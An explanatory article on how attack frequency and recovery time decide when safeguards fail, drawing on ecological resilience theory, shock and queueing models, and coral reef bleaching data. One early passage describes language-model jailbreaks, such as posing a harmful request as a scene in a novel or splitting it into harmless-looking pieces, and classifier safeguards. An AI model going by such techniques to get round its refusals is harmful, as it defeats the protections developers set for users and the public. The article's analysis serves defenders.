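# Attack frequency and recovery time: when safety mechanisms fail under repeated attack

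## What does it mean for attacks to outpace recovery?

A safety mechanism is any filter, rule, monitor, institution or norm meant to prevent harm. Examples include spam filters, building inspections and a chatbot's refusals. These mechanisms sometimes break down and people usually repair them, so the protection they give depends partly on how much time passes between breakdowns and how long each repair takes.

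If operators need seven days to restore a safeguard after each breach, and breaches come every 30 days, the safeguard is down for seven days and works for the other 23, which may be tolerable. Suppose instead that a breach comes every five days, each through a different hole, and one team repairs the holes in order. Each breach adds seven days of work, but the next comes after only five, so the backlog grows by two days each time. After 50 days and ten breaches, the team is 20 days behind. Hiring enough teams to start every repair at once removes the backlog, but at least one hole is still open at all times, and two are open for two days in every five. Someone who examined any single breach would not see this problem, because the operators repaired it in the usual seven days.

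### Shocks, intervals and repairs

A shock is a single event that weakens or bypasses a safety mechanism, such as an attack, a breach or a violation. The attack interval is the time between shocks. Its inverse is the attack rate, so an interval of five days is a rate of 73 shocks a year. Recovery time runs from the shock until the mechanism again protects as well as it did before. Attacks outpace recovery when the attack interval is shorter than the recovery time. Averages can hide this. Twelve breaches a year average about 30 days apart, but if six of them fall in one week, a safeguard that takes seven days to recover will be breached again before it has recovered.

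It is hard to define when a system works "as well as it did before". Pimm, Donohue and colleagues point out in *Measuring resilience is essential to understand it* (2019) that long records of animal populations and share prices rarely show a steady level, one clear blow and a return to the same level. They suggest timing the recovery of a fixed fraction of the loss, because a system that has lost more has more to regain and would otherwise look slow for that reason alone. For example, the Dow Jones share index fell 14 per cent after the 2001 attack on New York and took seven trading days to regain half the loss. After the crash of 1987 it fell 23 per cent and took 85 days to regain half. Similarly, a safeguard's recovery could be timed to the day the hole closed or to the day the safeguard again blocks as large a share of harmful material as it used to, and those days may be weeks apart.

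In software, the usual repair is a patch, a change that closes a known weakness. Many vendors release patches at a fixed interval, such as a month, called the patch cycle. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can exploit a weakness. It starts when the weakness appears, while recovery time starts when an attacker first exploits it. Suppose a faulty update opens a hole on 1 March, an attacker first uses it on 20 March, and the vendor releases a patch on 27 March. Recovery took seven days, but the exposure window was 26. An office that installs the patch two weeks late has an exposure window of 40 days. Security researchers also measure time-to-exploit, which runs from the release of a patch or the public disclosure of a weakness to its first known exploitation. Here it is minus seven days, because the attack came a week before the patch.

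Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have different safeguards. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. It might present the request as a scene in a novel, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. A jailbreak wave is a series of jailbreaks that appear or spread within a short period. Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges harmful. Developers can patch both the model and the classifier, though a model has no single faulty line of code to correct.

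The remaining term, threshold, means the level of damage beyond which a system no longer returns to its former state by itself. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) explains it with a raft. When people move about on a raft, it tilts and settles again. With a weight on top, they can move less before it tips. As the weight grows, the safe range of movement shrinks, until the raft flips no matter what they do. Little seems to change for the people on board until late in this process, which is why a sudden loss of stability can be more dangerous than slow sinking. A filter cannot repair itself, so for safeguards "by itself" has to include routine repair. Past the threshold, the usual patch no longer restores the old protection, perhaps because the secret that the filter guarded is now public.

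### Two meanings of resilience

Ecologists have argued about recovery for half a century, and much of the argument has been over the word "resilience". Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a faster return meaning greater stability. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb disturbance and still keep the same relationships between the system's parts. In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Pimm used "resilience" for what Holling had called stability, defining it as "how fast the variables return towards their equilibrium following a perturbation" (quoted in Meyer, 2015, *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*).

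Both usages survived, so Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave them separate names. Engineering resilience describes behaviour near one steady state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) notes that Holling's engineering resilience includes resistance, meaning how little a disturbance moves the system, while Pimm's measure is only the speed of return. Resistance and recovery can have different causes. In Meyer's example, the traits that keep plants from burning are not the traits that help them grow back after a fire.

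Meyer measures speed of return by the time a system takes to shrink a disturbance to 1/e of its original size, about 37 per cent, and Pimm's resilience is one divided by that time. A safeguard that takes ten days to shed 63 per cent of the damage would have a resilience of 0.1 per day. There is no such simple formula for the size of shock a system can absorb, which depends on where its threshold lies. Pimm and colleagues argue that for a complex system nobody can locate that threshold in advance without models and experiments.

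A system can do well on one measure of resilience and badly on the other. Holling's 1996 example is grassland in eastern and southern Africa, where herds of wild animals used to graze hard for short periods and then move on. Two groups of grasses grew there, one productive but sensitive to drought, the other deep-rooted and hardy. The animals preferred the productive grasses, so heavy grazing set those back and allowed the hardy ones to persist. Ranchers replaced these bursts with cattle at a steady, moderate density. This gave the productive grasses a constant advantage, and the land yielded more. But the hardy grasses had protected the soil and its water, and as they dwindled, a drought that the old grassland would have survived could turn the land over to woody shrubs. In Holling's terms, ecological resilience had fallen, even though engineering resilience might be high.

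Holling saw something similar in body temperature. Land animals that do not regulate their temperature can survive an internal range of about 40 degrees centigrade, aquatic ones about 30, and warm-blooded animals, which correct small deviations quickly, only about 20. He concluded that reducing variation inevitably lowers resilience in the part of the system being controlled. Three groups of animals are weak evidence that this is inevitable, but the group with the tightest control does have the narrowest range.

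Populations can also fluctuate widely and still persist. In the forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm, a moth whose larvae eat conifers, is very rare for decades and then multiplies until it kills most of the mature balsam fir. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The outbreaks hold back the fir, which would otherwise crowd out spruce and birch, and the whole community has persisted despite its unstable numbers. Pimm and colleagues cite a detailed later analysis that rejects the budworm as a case of an ecosystem flipping between two states. That objection counts more against the supposed threshold between states than against the budworm as an example of persistence despite large swings.

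Repairing a safeguard quickly doesn't prove that it can withstand a large shock. A company may restore a filter within hours every time it fails and still have no way to handle one very large leak. Slow recovery doesn't prove fragility either, since a court system may take years to recover from a scandal and still survive many of them.

Meyer shows that once shocks repeat, return speed matters for ecological resilience too, because the outcome depends on how far the system gets back towards safety before the next shock. Return speed can also vary with the size of the shock. In Pimm's simple model, the time to shed a given fraction of the damage is the same for large and small shocks, but *Return times and resilience*, an appendix to the raft paper, works through a model with a threshold, in which the system returns quickly after a small shock, slowly after one that leaves it near the threshold,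 and not at all after one that pushes it past. So an operator who has timed repairs only after minor breaches does not know how long recovery from a major one would take.

### Three ways to fail

In the opening example, the gap in protection never closes because repairs take longer than the attackers need to cause the next breach. No damage carries over from one breach to the next, and the repair teams are as good on the last day as on the first. This is the easiest failure to detect, since anyone with a log of breaches and repairs can compare how long each takes. The failure need not be total, because a safeguard with one hole always open may still stop everyone who doesn't know about the hole.

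Damage can also add up until it crosses a threshold, even when every hole is closed within an hour. Suppose each breach lowers users' trust in a service by ten points, and trust recovers by one point a day. Trust recovers fully between breaches that come 12 days apart, but if they come every seven days, each one leaves three more points of loss unrecovered when the next one comes. If users leave for good once the loss passes 25 points, the seventh breach drives them away, though it is no bigger than the earlier ones. Paine, Tegner and Johnson (1998) argued in *Compounded Perturbations Yield Ecological Surprises* that the same is true of natural communities. Disturbances do more serious harm when they fall within a community's normal recovery time, and some changes of state seem to have needed three or more disturbances.

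Thresholds are difficult to prove after the fact. In the Great Lakes of North America, herring and whitefish stocks collapsed suddenly after years of large catches and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling interpreted this as a shift to a different stable state. Pimm and colleagues reply that a failure to recover may have other causes, such as continued catches, including accidental ones, or evolutionary change in the fish. Similarly, a safeguard that stays weak after a run of attacks may have crossed a threshold, or it may still be under attack.

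In the last kind of failure, the capacity to repair can itself wear out. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses the term decompensation for a system that exhausts its ability to respond as disturbances cascade. Its responses become "too slow and stale to keep pace with the tempo of events". The quantity to watch is saturation, the share of response capacity already taken up by current events. Suppose breaches come every ten days and the first repair takes seven, but overtime and staff departures make each later repair half a day longer than the one before. The eighth repair takes ten and a half days. From then on, each new breach arrives before the previous one is repaired, even though the attackers have not sped up.

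This decline is easy to miss from outside. Woods, a systems engineer who has studied hospitals and spaceflight accidents, observes that responsible people make up for weaknesses by anticipating bottlenecks and filling gaps. Others in the organisation then see good results and may cut the resources that produced them. The reserve can therefore shrink while recovery time stays steady, and the loss will not show up in a log of breaches until repairs slow down.

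### How far the comparison holds

Forests, filters and courts have little in common except that shocks damage them and something restores them, so describing them all in terms of intervals and recovery times is an analogy that calls for caution. Unlike a storm, an attacker can learn from the last attempt and wait for the day when the repair team is busiest. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems (NIST, 2025) sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, none of which a storm has. Defenders learn as well. MBIE's *Resilience definitions*, from New Zealand's business ministry, lists "bouncing forward", which includes learning and preparing for future shocks, alongside bouncing back and absorbing shocks. Return to the former state is the wrong standard for a repair that leaves a safeguard better than it was.

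The fields also differ in how well anyone can test the analogy. Pollution might push the Baltic Sea past a point of no return, but Ludwig and colleagues wrote that there is no second Baltic to experiment on, and so "only analogies to guide action". Researchers mostly can't experiment on a copy of a norm or public institution either. But a developer can copy a classifier and have testers attack the copy at any rate they like. The analogy would gain support if safeguards in several fields failed at about the point where the time between attacks drops below the recovery time. It would lose support if many of them held up well under much faster attack, or collapsed despite having ample time to recover.

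## When do repeated shocks break a system that survives each one alone?

One shock can make the next more dangerous by leaving damage that has only partly healed, a short period in which another shock would be fatal, a hole that nobody has closed yet, or one more job for a busy repair team. Each case needs its own model, and the models differ on how far apart shocks must be for the system to survive and on whether a defender gains more from slower attacks or faster repairs.

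### Damage that heals gradually

With cases such as storms on reefs and fires on grassland in mind, Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018) modelled systems that alternate between gradual recovery (flow) and sudden shocks (kicks) in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*. In the simplest flow-kick model, every kick adds the same damage k, kicks come every t days, and damage heals at a rate of r times its current amount. After t days, a fraction e^(−rt) of the damage remains.

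Damage builds up until the system heals as much between two kicks as one kick adds. Let D be the damage just after a kick. When the next kick comes, De^(−rt) is still there, and adding k brings it back to D. So D = De^(−rt) + k, which gives

D = k/(1 − e^(−rt)).

*Continuation of fixed points and bifurcations from ODE to flow-kick disturbance models* (Meyer, Fusco and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for the water in bare desert soil just after periodic rain. *A flow-kick framework for exploring resilience* (Zeeman, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2017) shows that with proportional healing there is only one such balance point.

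Suppose k is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 and r is 0.1 per day, so damage shrinks by a little under a tenth each day. One shock alone does no lasting harm. If shocks come every 12 days, the damage just after each one climbs from 0.30 to 0.39 and 0.42, and levels off at 0.43. If they come every eight days, it climbs from 0.30 to 0.43 and 0.495, and the fourth shock takes it to 0.52, past the threshold. The system eventually breaks if shocks come less than 9.2 days apart. At that interval, 40 per cent of the damage remains when the next shock comes, so the system can survive shocks that arrive well before it has fully recovered. It only has to heal by 0.3 between shocks, and it heals faster when there is more damage.

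If r doubles, the minimum interval halves. The interval grows faster than the size of the shocks. Shocks of 0.1 need to be only 2.2 days apart, but shocks of 0.45 need 23 days, because each one takes the system most of the way to the threshold. The threshold can also fall over time. *An optimal replacement policy under variable shocks and self-healing patterns* (2024) models a system in which shocks come at random, damage heals between them, and the amount of damage the system can tolerate falls as it ages. If the threshold in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the minimum interval would rise to 13.9 days. A system that had survived a shock every ten days for years would then fail under the same shocks.

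### When longer intervals cause collapse

The threshold in that example is imposed from outside, but Meyer and colleagues also modelled a fish stock whose threshold comes from its own growth. The stock has two stable states, 100 kilotonnes and zero. If nobody fishes, a stock above 20 kilotonnes grows back to 100, and a stock below 20 dies out.

Harvesting 12 kilotonnes every three months is sustainable, and the stock settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85 kilotonnes. Harvesting 40 kilotonnes every ten months takes the same 48 kilotonnes a year but destroys the stock, even though a single harvest of that size would leave a full stock at 60 kilotonnes, three times the threshold.

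Solving the paper's growth equation harvest by harvest shows that this collapse would be hard to notice. The first harvest leaves 60 kilotonnes, and the next four leave 55, 52, 51 and 49. By then the stock is losing little more than one kilotonne per harvest and appears to be stabilizing. Then the losses grow again, and the twelfth harvest, nine years after the first, takes the stock below 20 kilotonnes. Harvesting slightly less often, every ten and a half months, would have been sustainable.

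This is because the stock grows fastest, by about 52 kilotonnes a year, when it is near 70 kilotonnes. Small, frequent harvests keep it near that level, while large ones move it through levels where it grows more slowly. Meyer and colleagues prove a general test for systems with one variable whose growth rate has a single peak. Such a system survives if the interval between kicks is longer than the time it needs to regain what one kick removes, starting from the level where that recovery is fastest. For this stock, the interval must exceed about 2.8 months for a harvest of 12 kilotonnes and 10.4 months for one of 40, so it has to increase by a larger proportion than the harvest does.

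Other models behave the same way. With the proportional healing of the earlier example, the system survives shocks of 0.3 every 12 days, but shocks of 0.45 every 18 days push it across the threshold at the second shock, even though the average rate of damage is the same. Meyer, Fusco and colleagues found that predators and prey could coexist when hunters took 20 per cent of the predators at regular intervals, but that the predators died out when hunters took 80 per cent at intervals four times as long. An operator who reports only the average damage per year would miss this difference.

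In those cases the shocks grew along with the intervals. Longer intervals can also cause collapse when the shocks stay the same size, but only in systems that take more than one variable to describe. Meyer and colleagues show this with a simple model of Atlantic circulation that tracks temperature and salinity. Each pulse of glacial meltwater lowers the salinity of the northern water by 0.1 units. When the pulses come 0.1 time units apart, the system can still return to its present state, but when they come 1 time unit apart, it ends up in another state, in which the water circulates in the opposite direction. This happens because the model ocean moves further away from its present state before returning to it. A longer interval gives it time to drift far enough for a pulse of the same size to push it over the boundary.

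A safeguard could have a similar weakness if repairing it lowered protection before raising it. Suppose a company responds to a breach by taking people off monitoring for a week to write a patch. Protection is then lower a few days after the breach than on the day it happened, and another breach does more harm if it comes later that week.

### What two common measures miss

The fishery model also shows that Holling's two kinds of resilience (how large a single shock a safeguard can absorb and how quickly it recovers from small ones) are not enough for a defender to work out how often the safeguard can take medium-sized shocks. Meyer and colleagues compared the stock with one that had the same full size, threshold and speed of return after a small shock, but grew more slowly between the threshold and full size. At 60 kilotonnes, for example, the slower stock grows about a third less. It collapses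 under some harvests that the faster stock survives.

Routine shocks also reduce the size of the exceptional shock a system can survive. While boats take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock collapses if it falls below 54 kilotonnes, unless the fishing stops. Without fishing, the threshold is 20 kilotonnes. An extra loss of 35 kilotonnes is enough to destroy the fished stock, which could have absorbed a loss of almost 80 if nobody had been fishing. Similarly, a safeguard that copes with a steady stream of small breaches may be able to absorb a much smaller additional breach than it could when tested without them.

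Few real shocks come at regular intervals. For systems with one variable, Meyer and colleagues prove that random kicks are safe if repeating the largest possible kick at the shortest possible interval would be safe. If some possible combinations of kick size and interval are safe and others are not, the theory does not predict the outcome. The guarantee also requires a minimum interval between kicks, which many kinds of attack do not have.

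### Two shocks too close together

Suppose the safeguard that can survive a shock of 0.3 every 12 days faces shocks that come at random, on average 12 days apart. Two shocks within about four days of each other would push it past the threshold, even if it was undamaged before. After each shock, the chance that the next comes that soon is about 29 per cent, so the safeguard is unlikely to last long.

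In reliability engineering's delta-shock model, only the time between shocks matters. The system fails the first time two successive shocks come less than d days apart, and it recovers completely after any longer gap. *On a run-based δ-shock model with two critical levels* (Finkelstein, Lorvand and Farhadian, 2026) gives the example of a transistor that normally runs at 40 degrees centigrade and may burn out above 75. Each electrical shock heats it by 20 degrees, and it takes three minutes to cool down. One shock is harmless, but if another follows almost at once, the temperature reaches nearly 80 degrees.

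The usual assumption is that shocks follow a Poisson process, which means that they come independently of one another at a constant average rate a. The chance that the next shock comes within d days is then 1 − e^(−ad). Start the clock just after a shock and call the mean remaining life L. On average 1/a days pass before the next shock. With probability e^(−ad), that gap was longer than d, and the system is back where it started, with a mean remaining life of L. Otherwise it has failed. So L = 1/a + e^(−ad)L, which gives

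L = 1/(a(1 − e^(−ad))).

When ad is small, 1 − e^(−ad) is close to ad, so L is about 1/(a²d).

With one shock per 30 days and a recovery time of three days, the mean life is 315 days. This is counted from a shock, which Finkelstein and colleagues note is the convention. Counting from a quiet period instead adds 30 days, the average wait for the first shock. Individual lifetimes can vary widely. Nearly one system in ten fails at the next shock. The standard deviation is 343 days, according to a formula in Arunachalam's *Generalized Shock Model Based On The Frequency of Shocks* (2016).

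Doubling the attack rate cuts the mean life from 315 days to 83, about a quarter as long. Halving the recovery time raises it to 615 days, a little less than double. The attack rate has the larger effect because failure takes two attacks. Each attack starts a period of weakness lasting d days, so doubling the rate makes these periods twice as frequent and also roughly doubles the chance that each contains another attack. Recovery time affects only the length of each period. To offset a doubled attack rate, the defender in this example would have to cut recovery time from three days to under 18 hours.

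When attacks are very frequent, recovery time matters even less. With one shock a day and a recovery time of three days, nearly every gap between shocks is too short for the system to recover, and the mean life is barely more than a day. Doubling the attack rate cuts it to half a day, while halving the recovery time raises it only to 1.3 days. Recovery would have to take much less than a day for the mean life to grow substantially.

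A fixed recovery time is often unrealistic. Goyal, Hazra and Finkelstein (2022), in *On the general δ-shock model*, point out that a bridge takes longer to recover from a strong earthquake than from a weak one, and longer when it is old. They let recovery time grow with both the size of the shock and the age of the system, and find that the system's mean life falls as either effect gets stronger. They also work out when to replace a system instead of repairing it. In their example, every repair leaves the system needing 6 per cent more time to recover from later shocks, and each repair takes 25 per cent longer than the one before. The cheapest policy is to replace it after its sixth failure. The costs are invented, but the same choice between repair and replacement arises for a safeguard whose patches have made it slower to repair.

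Some systems can survive a few short gaps between shocks. In Arunachalam's version, the system fails only after a set number of short gaps, and its mean life grows in proportion to that number. A safeguard that survives one short gap and fails at the next would last 630 days on average instead of 315. Finkelstein and colleagues use two critical gaps. A very short gap is fatal at once, while moderately short gaps are fatal only when several come in a row, because each leaves the system not quite recovered. This model is a compromise between the delta-shock model and gradual healing. It fits the transistor better than the delta-shock model does, since the transistor doesn't stay fully hot for three minutes and then suddenly cool.

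### Attacks that come in bursts

Arunachalam shows that, for any pattern of independent gaps between attacks, the mean life is the average gap divided by the share of gaps shorter than the recovery time d. The mean life can therefore vary enormously even when the average attack rate stays the same. The results below assume a recovery time of three days and an average of one attack per 30 days.

| Pattern of attacks | Gaps under three days | Mean life |
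|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 30 days | None | No failure |
| Every gap length from 0 to 60 days equally likely | 5% | 600 days |
| Poisson | 9.5% | 315 days |
| Half the gaps one day long, half 59 days | 50% | 60 days |

For a safeguard that fails at the second attack, many small bursts are more dangerous than a few large ones with the same total number of attacks. Suppose attacks come in close pairs, and the pairs arrive at random, one per 60 days on average. A safeguard that starts in a quiet period lasts 60 days on average. If the same number of attacks come in bursts of ten, the bursts are 300 days apart on average, so the safeguard lasts 300 days on average. The last eight attacks in a burst add nothing because the second has already broken the safeguard.

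Computer disks offer some evidence of how far real failures depart from the Poisson pattern, even without an attacker. RAID 5, a common storage design, spreads data over several disks so that any one can fail without loss. The system then rebuilds the lost contents on a new disk, typically over a few hours, but if another disk fails during that time, data may be permanently lost. *Disk failures in the real world*, by Schroeder and Gibson, analysed replacement records for about 100,000 disks. StorageMojo's *everything you know about disks is wrong* (2007) quotes a passage from the paper reporting that two disks in one cluster of machines were four times as likely to fail within the same hour as the usual model predicts. If that factor applied to the whole rebuilding period, the usual model would overestimate how long the data last by a factor of about four.

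Attacks may cluster because one leads to another. In a Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. *Systemic risk in a mean-field model of interbank lending with self-exciting shocks* (2017) applies this idea to banks, where one default can lead to others. Suppose each attack, including each imitation, inspires 0.8 further imitations on average. One original attack then leads to a burst averaging 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 attacks. The average is two attacks with 0.5 imitations per attack and 20 with 0.95, so small changes in how readily people copy an attack can greatly change the size of a burst. A defender also needs to know how long a burst will last. *On the Cluster Duration Distribution of the Markovian Hawkes Process* (2026) derives the mean duration for the most widely used version of the model.

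In all of these models, the timing of shocks doesn't depend on how weak the system is, so none of the models describes an attacker who waits for a weak moment. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (Schreiber, 2025) extends flow-kick theory to kicks whose timing depends on the system's state, but its examples are biological, such as laboratory cultures that researchers dilute whenever they reach a certain density.

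### Holes that stay open

Many safeguards have separate holes, each of which stays open until someone closes it. Suppose that new holes appear at random at a rate a, that each stays open for R days on average, and that work on one doesn't delay work on another. If every hole stays open for exactly R days, the holes open now are those that appeared in the last R days. Their average number is aR, and with Poisson arrivals the chance that there are none is

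e^(−aR).

The formula still holds if some holes stay open longer than others, as long as the average is R.

With two new holes a month and seven days to close each, the safeguard has no open hole 63 per cent of the time. On average, periods with no open hole last 15 days and alternate with periods of about nine days in which at least one is open. The share of time without a hole depends only on the product of attack rate and repair time, so halving either one raises it from 63 to 79 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent at the original attack rate, the defender would have to close each hole in about three and a half hours. If a new hole appeared every day and still took seven days to close, the safeguard would be free of holes for about eight hours a year.

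By this measure, bursts help the defender. If the two monthly holes always appear together and each stays open for exactly seven days, their open periods overlap and the share of time without a hole rises to 79 per cent. Evenly spaced holes are worse for the defender than random ones. The earlier safeguard, which was breached every five days and took seven days to repair, was never intact. If the breaches came at random at the same average rate, it would be intact about a quarter of the time.

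The formula treats one open hole as a failure, which is reasonable if attackers find holes quickly and need only one. It is too pessimistic if most holes are closed before attackers learn of them. In that case, *a* should include only the holes that attackers know about, and *R* should be measured from the day they find out.

### A queue for repairs

The open-hole formula keeps R the same however many holes appear, which makes sense only if there are enough people to work on all of them at once. Suppose instead that one team repairs holes in the order they appear. It can complete m repairs a month when it is busy, and new holes arrive at random at a monthly rate of a. Repair times also vary at random, and the time already spent on a repair gives no clue to how much is left.

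Let T be the mean time from the appearance of a hole to its repair. The average number of holes waiting or under repair is the number that arrive each month times how long each one stays, or aT. A new hole therefore has aT repairs ahead of it on average, plus its own, and each takes 1/m. So T = (aT + 1)/m, which gives

T = 1/(m − a).

A team that can complete ten repairs a month needs three days for each. With five new holes a month, the mean time to repair is six days. With eight it is 15 days, with nine it is 30, and with nine and a half it is 60. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. When the attack rate rises by 80 per cent, from five to nine holes a month, the mean time to repair becomes five times as long, even though the team works just as fast. A defender therefore can't rely on a recovery time measured in a quiet month once attacks become more frequent.

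How quickly a system recovers depends on its spare capacity, m − a. A team that can complete ten repairs a month and receives five new holes a month will clear a sudden backlog of 20 in about four months. If it receives nine a month, the same backlog takes 20 months. Woods's measure of saturation, the share of capacity already in use, is a/m in this model. It gives little warning near the limit, because it rises only from 90 to 95 per cent while the time to repair doubles from 30 days to 60.

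Holes take longer to repair when they arrive in bursts. If they arrive five at a time, each waits on average for two others from its own batch as well as for the earlier backlog. This triples the mean time to repair at the same average rate, so with five new holes a month it rises from six days to 18. More predictable repair times shorten the delay. If every repair took exactly three days, the mean time to repair with nine new holes a month would be 16.5 days instead of 30.

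The team can also change the order in which it fixes holes. Suppose two of the nine holes that appear each month are severe, and the team drops everything else when one appears. Severe holes then stay open for less than four days on average, and the others for more than 37. This may be worth doing if the severe holes cause most of the harm, though it doesn't add any capacity.

### Which model fits which safeguard

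Trust, habits and morale weaken and recover gradually, so the flow-kick model suits safeguards that depend on them, such as a norm against political violence or the authority of an inspectorate. If trust recovers on its own when violations stop, the model with proportional healing may be enough. But if people stop following a norm once too few others do, the fish stock is a closer comparison, and a few large violations may do more lasting harm than many small ones.

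The delta-shock model suits safeguards that can absorb one failure but not a second before the first is repaired, such as a hospital's single backup generator or an agency with staff for only one emergency at a time. The average number of incidents per year is a poor guide to risk for these safeguards, so the defender needs a record of the time between incidents.

The open-hole formula is the natural starting point for software flaws and language model jailbreaks, because attackers can use one weakness without touching the others. It assumes that different people can close different holes at the same time. The queue model is more realistic when a fixed staff has to handle every case, as in content moderation, courts and inspections.

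One safeguard may need several models. A company may have separate holes in its software, a single team to patch them, and customers whose trust falls with each breach. It can use its repair log to help choose between the open-hole formula and the queue. If repairs take about as long in busy months as in quiet ones, the holes are probably closing independently. If repairs take longer when many holes are open, the team is short of capacity, and a further rise in attacks will slow repairs by more than the company would predict from quieter months.

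## What happens in nature when disturbances come closer together?

Ecologists have studied this question in forests, shrublands and coral reefs, where recovery takes years or centuries and mostly happens without human help. Their evidence includes simulations and decades of field records.

### How much is hit, as well as how often

In *Landscape Disturbance Models and the Long-term Dynamics of Natural Areas*, Turner, Romme and Gardner describe a model they published with colleagues in 1993. The model classifies landscapes by two ratios. The time ratio, T, is the interval between disturbances divided by the time a disturbed site takes to become mature again. The area ratio, S, is the area of one disturbance divided by that of the whole landscape. If T is below 1, the next disturbance comes before the last disturbed site has recovered.

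The model landscape is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, all mature at the start. At regular intervals, a square disturbance lands in a random place and sets every cell it covers back to the youngest of eight stages. Each cell then moves up one stage per time step. When disturbances were small and rare, the mix of young and mature cells barely changed. The mix varied a great deal at intermediate sizes and intervals, and it varied most when disturbances covered more than half the landscape and came very rarely. Some landscapes with large disturbances also looked steady, but only because most of their cells were always young.

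A time ratio below 1 can be harmless if each disturbance is small. Each one covers a given cell with probability S, and 1/T of them occur within one recovery time. The average share of cells that have escaped them all, and are therefore mature, is

(1 − S)^(1/T).

In Yellowstone National Park, burned forest takes about 300 years to mature. The largest fires between 1972 and 1987 burned about 1 per cent of the park in a year, and fires of that size return about every 15 years. The interval between them is only a twentieth of the recovery time (T = 0.05), but because they burn so little of the park (S = 0.01), the formula gives 82 per cent mature forest at any time. If fires burned 36 per cent of the park every 15 years, almost none of it would be mature.

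In 1988, fires burned about 36 per cent of Yellowstone. Fires on that scale return about every 300 years, so T is about 1, and Turner and colleagues class the park as stable but highly variable. Someone with only the records from 1972 to 1987 would have thought the park was steady. Turner and colleagues also cite a study of the Boundary Waters, a wilderness in Minnesota, where the largest disturbance mattered more to stability than the average one. Harvey, Hart and Cansler (2022) likewise write that equilibrium is rare in ecosystems and depends on the scale of observation.

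Turner and colleagues expect that very large and frequent disturbances can also change a landscape permanently, because some species may fail to re-establish themselves. Their simulation could not show this because it assumed that seeds for every stage were always available, so every cell would eventually recover if left undisturbed.

### When damaged patches merge

*The Impact of Spatial and Temporal Dimensions of Disturbances on Ecosystem Stability* (Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau, 2018) uses three models. In one, a population dies out wherever its density falls below 40 per cent of the maximum, and an empty patch recovers only when organisms spread in from its edges. In the other two, a thinned patch can regrow by itself, though slowly in one of them. Disturbances come at random times and places, and no single disturbance is strong enough to destroy the whole system.

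When disturbances were infrequent, the system's recovery from one disturbance could be used to predict how much its total biomass would fluctuate. Above a certain frequency, damaged patches began to join into clusters, the fluctuations grew larger than predicted, and in the model with the 40 per cent limit the entire population could die out. An empty strip twice as wide takes about twice as long to fill from its edges, which leaves more time for another disturbance to widen it.

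The danger also depended on how widely each disturbance spread its damage. If a disturbance removes just over 60 per cent of the biomass from an area, the area falls below the limit and the rest dies too. Spreading the damage this way can empty about two-thirds more land than removing the same amount of biomass by clearing a smaller area completely.

Zelnik and colleagues distinguish this collapse from the usual kind of tipping point, in which a change such as rising temperature gradually weakens the system. Here the organisms and the size of the disturbances stay the same, and only the frequency changes. The result is purely theoretical, and they say it should be checked against real ecosystems that have collapsed, such as coral reefs that algae have taken over.

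### Coral reefs

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live in their tissue. In water that is too warm, they lose the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching. Many corals die if this lasts for months. Hughes, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial and temporal patterns of mass bleaching of corals in the Anthropocene*, compiled bleaching records from 1980 to 2016 for 100 reef locations in 54 countries. They found 300 severe episodes, defined as those that affected more than 30 per cent of the corals across tens to hundreds of kilometres.

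In the early 1980s, a typical reef location could expect severe bleaching once every 27 years. By 2016 it was once every 5.9 years. Even the fastest-growing species in a mature reef community take 10 to 15 years to recover, and the rest take much longer. Turner's time ratio, the interval between disturbances divided by the recovery time, therefore fell from about 2 to about 0.5 for the fastest-growing species. The yearly risk of severe bleaching rose from 4 to 17 per cent. If each year's risk were independent, a location's chance of avoiding severe bleaching for ten years would have fallen from about two in three to about one in six.

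The area ratio was also high, since the bleaching of 2015 and 2016 affected 75 of the 100 locations, and only six had escaped severe bleaching over the whole period. This leaves fewer healthy reefs from which young corals can spread. The trend varied by region, and most locations in the western Atlantic had avoided a major event since 2010. Hughes and colleagues counted bleaching, which corals can survive, and took their recovery times from other studies. Their data show that reefs have too little time to recover fully, but they don't measure how much coral the reefs have lost.

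The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026) draws on surveys of 36,886 sites. The average share of reef surface covered by living hard coral fell from 30.2 per cent in 1980–2009 to 27.3 per cent in 2020–2024, and to 25.8 per cent in 2024 alone. Each of the four global bleaching events since 1998 coincided with a loss of 6.5 to 9.9 per cent of the coral then alive. In the network's simulations, coral cover declines continually if major disturbances come more than once a decade. Since 2010, global bleaching has returned every four to six years.

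Xinhua's *Marine heatwaves leave coral reefs less time to recover* (2026) also reports that many corals need at least five years to mature and begin reproducing. At the current frequency of heatwaves, a coral that settles just after one may breed for only a season or two before the next.

The latest global bleaching event was the largest so far. Heat capable of causing bleaching reached 84 per cent of the world's reef area between early 2023 and mid-2025, according to *World's Fourth Mass Coral Bleaching Event Likely Ended in 2025* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Current Global Bleaching* (2026) gives 68 per cent for the previous event, in 2014–2017. Both figures measure exposure to heat, not how much coral bleached, as the head of the monitoring programme explained in Science Feedback's *84% of the world's reefs recently experienced bleaching-level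 heat stress*. He now expects reefs to bleach almost every year, which makes it hard to say when one global event ends and another begins. The interval between events would then no longer be a useful measure, because reefs would have hardly any time to recover.

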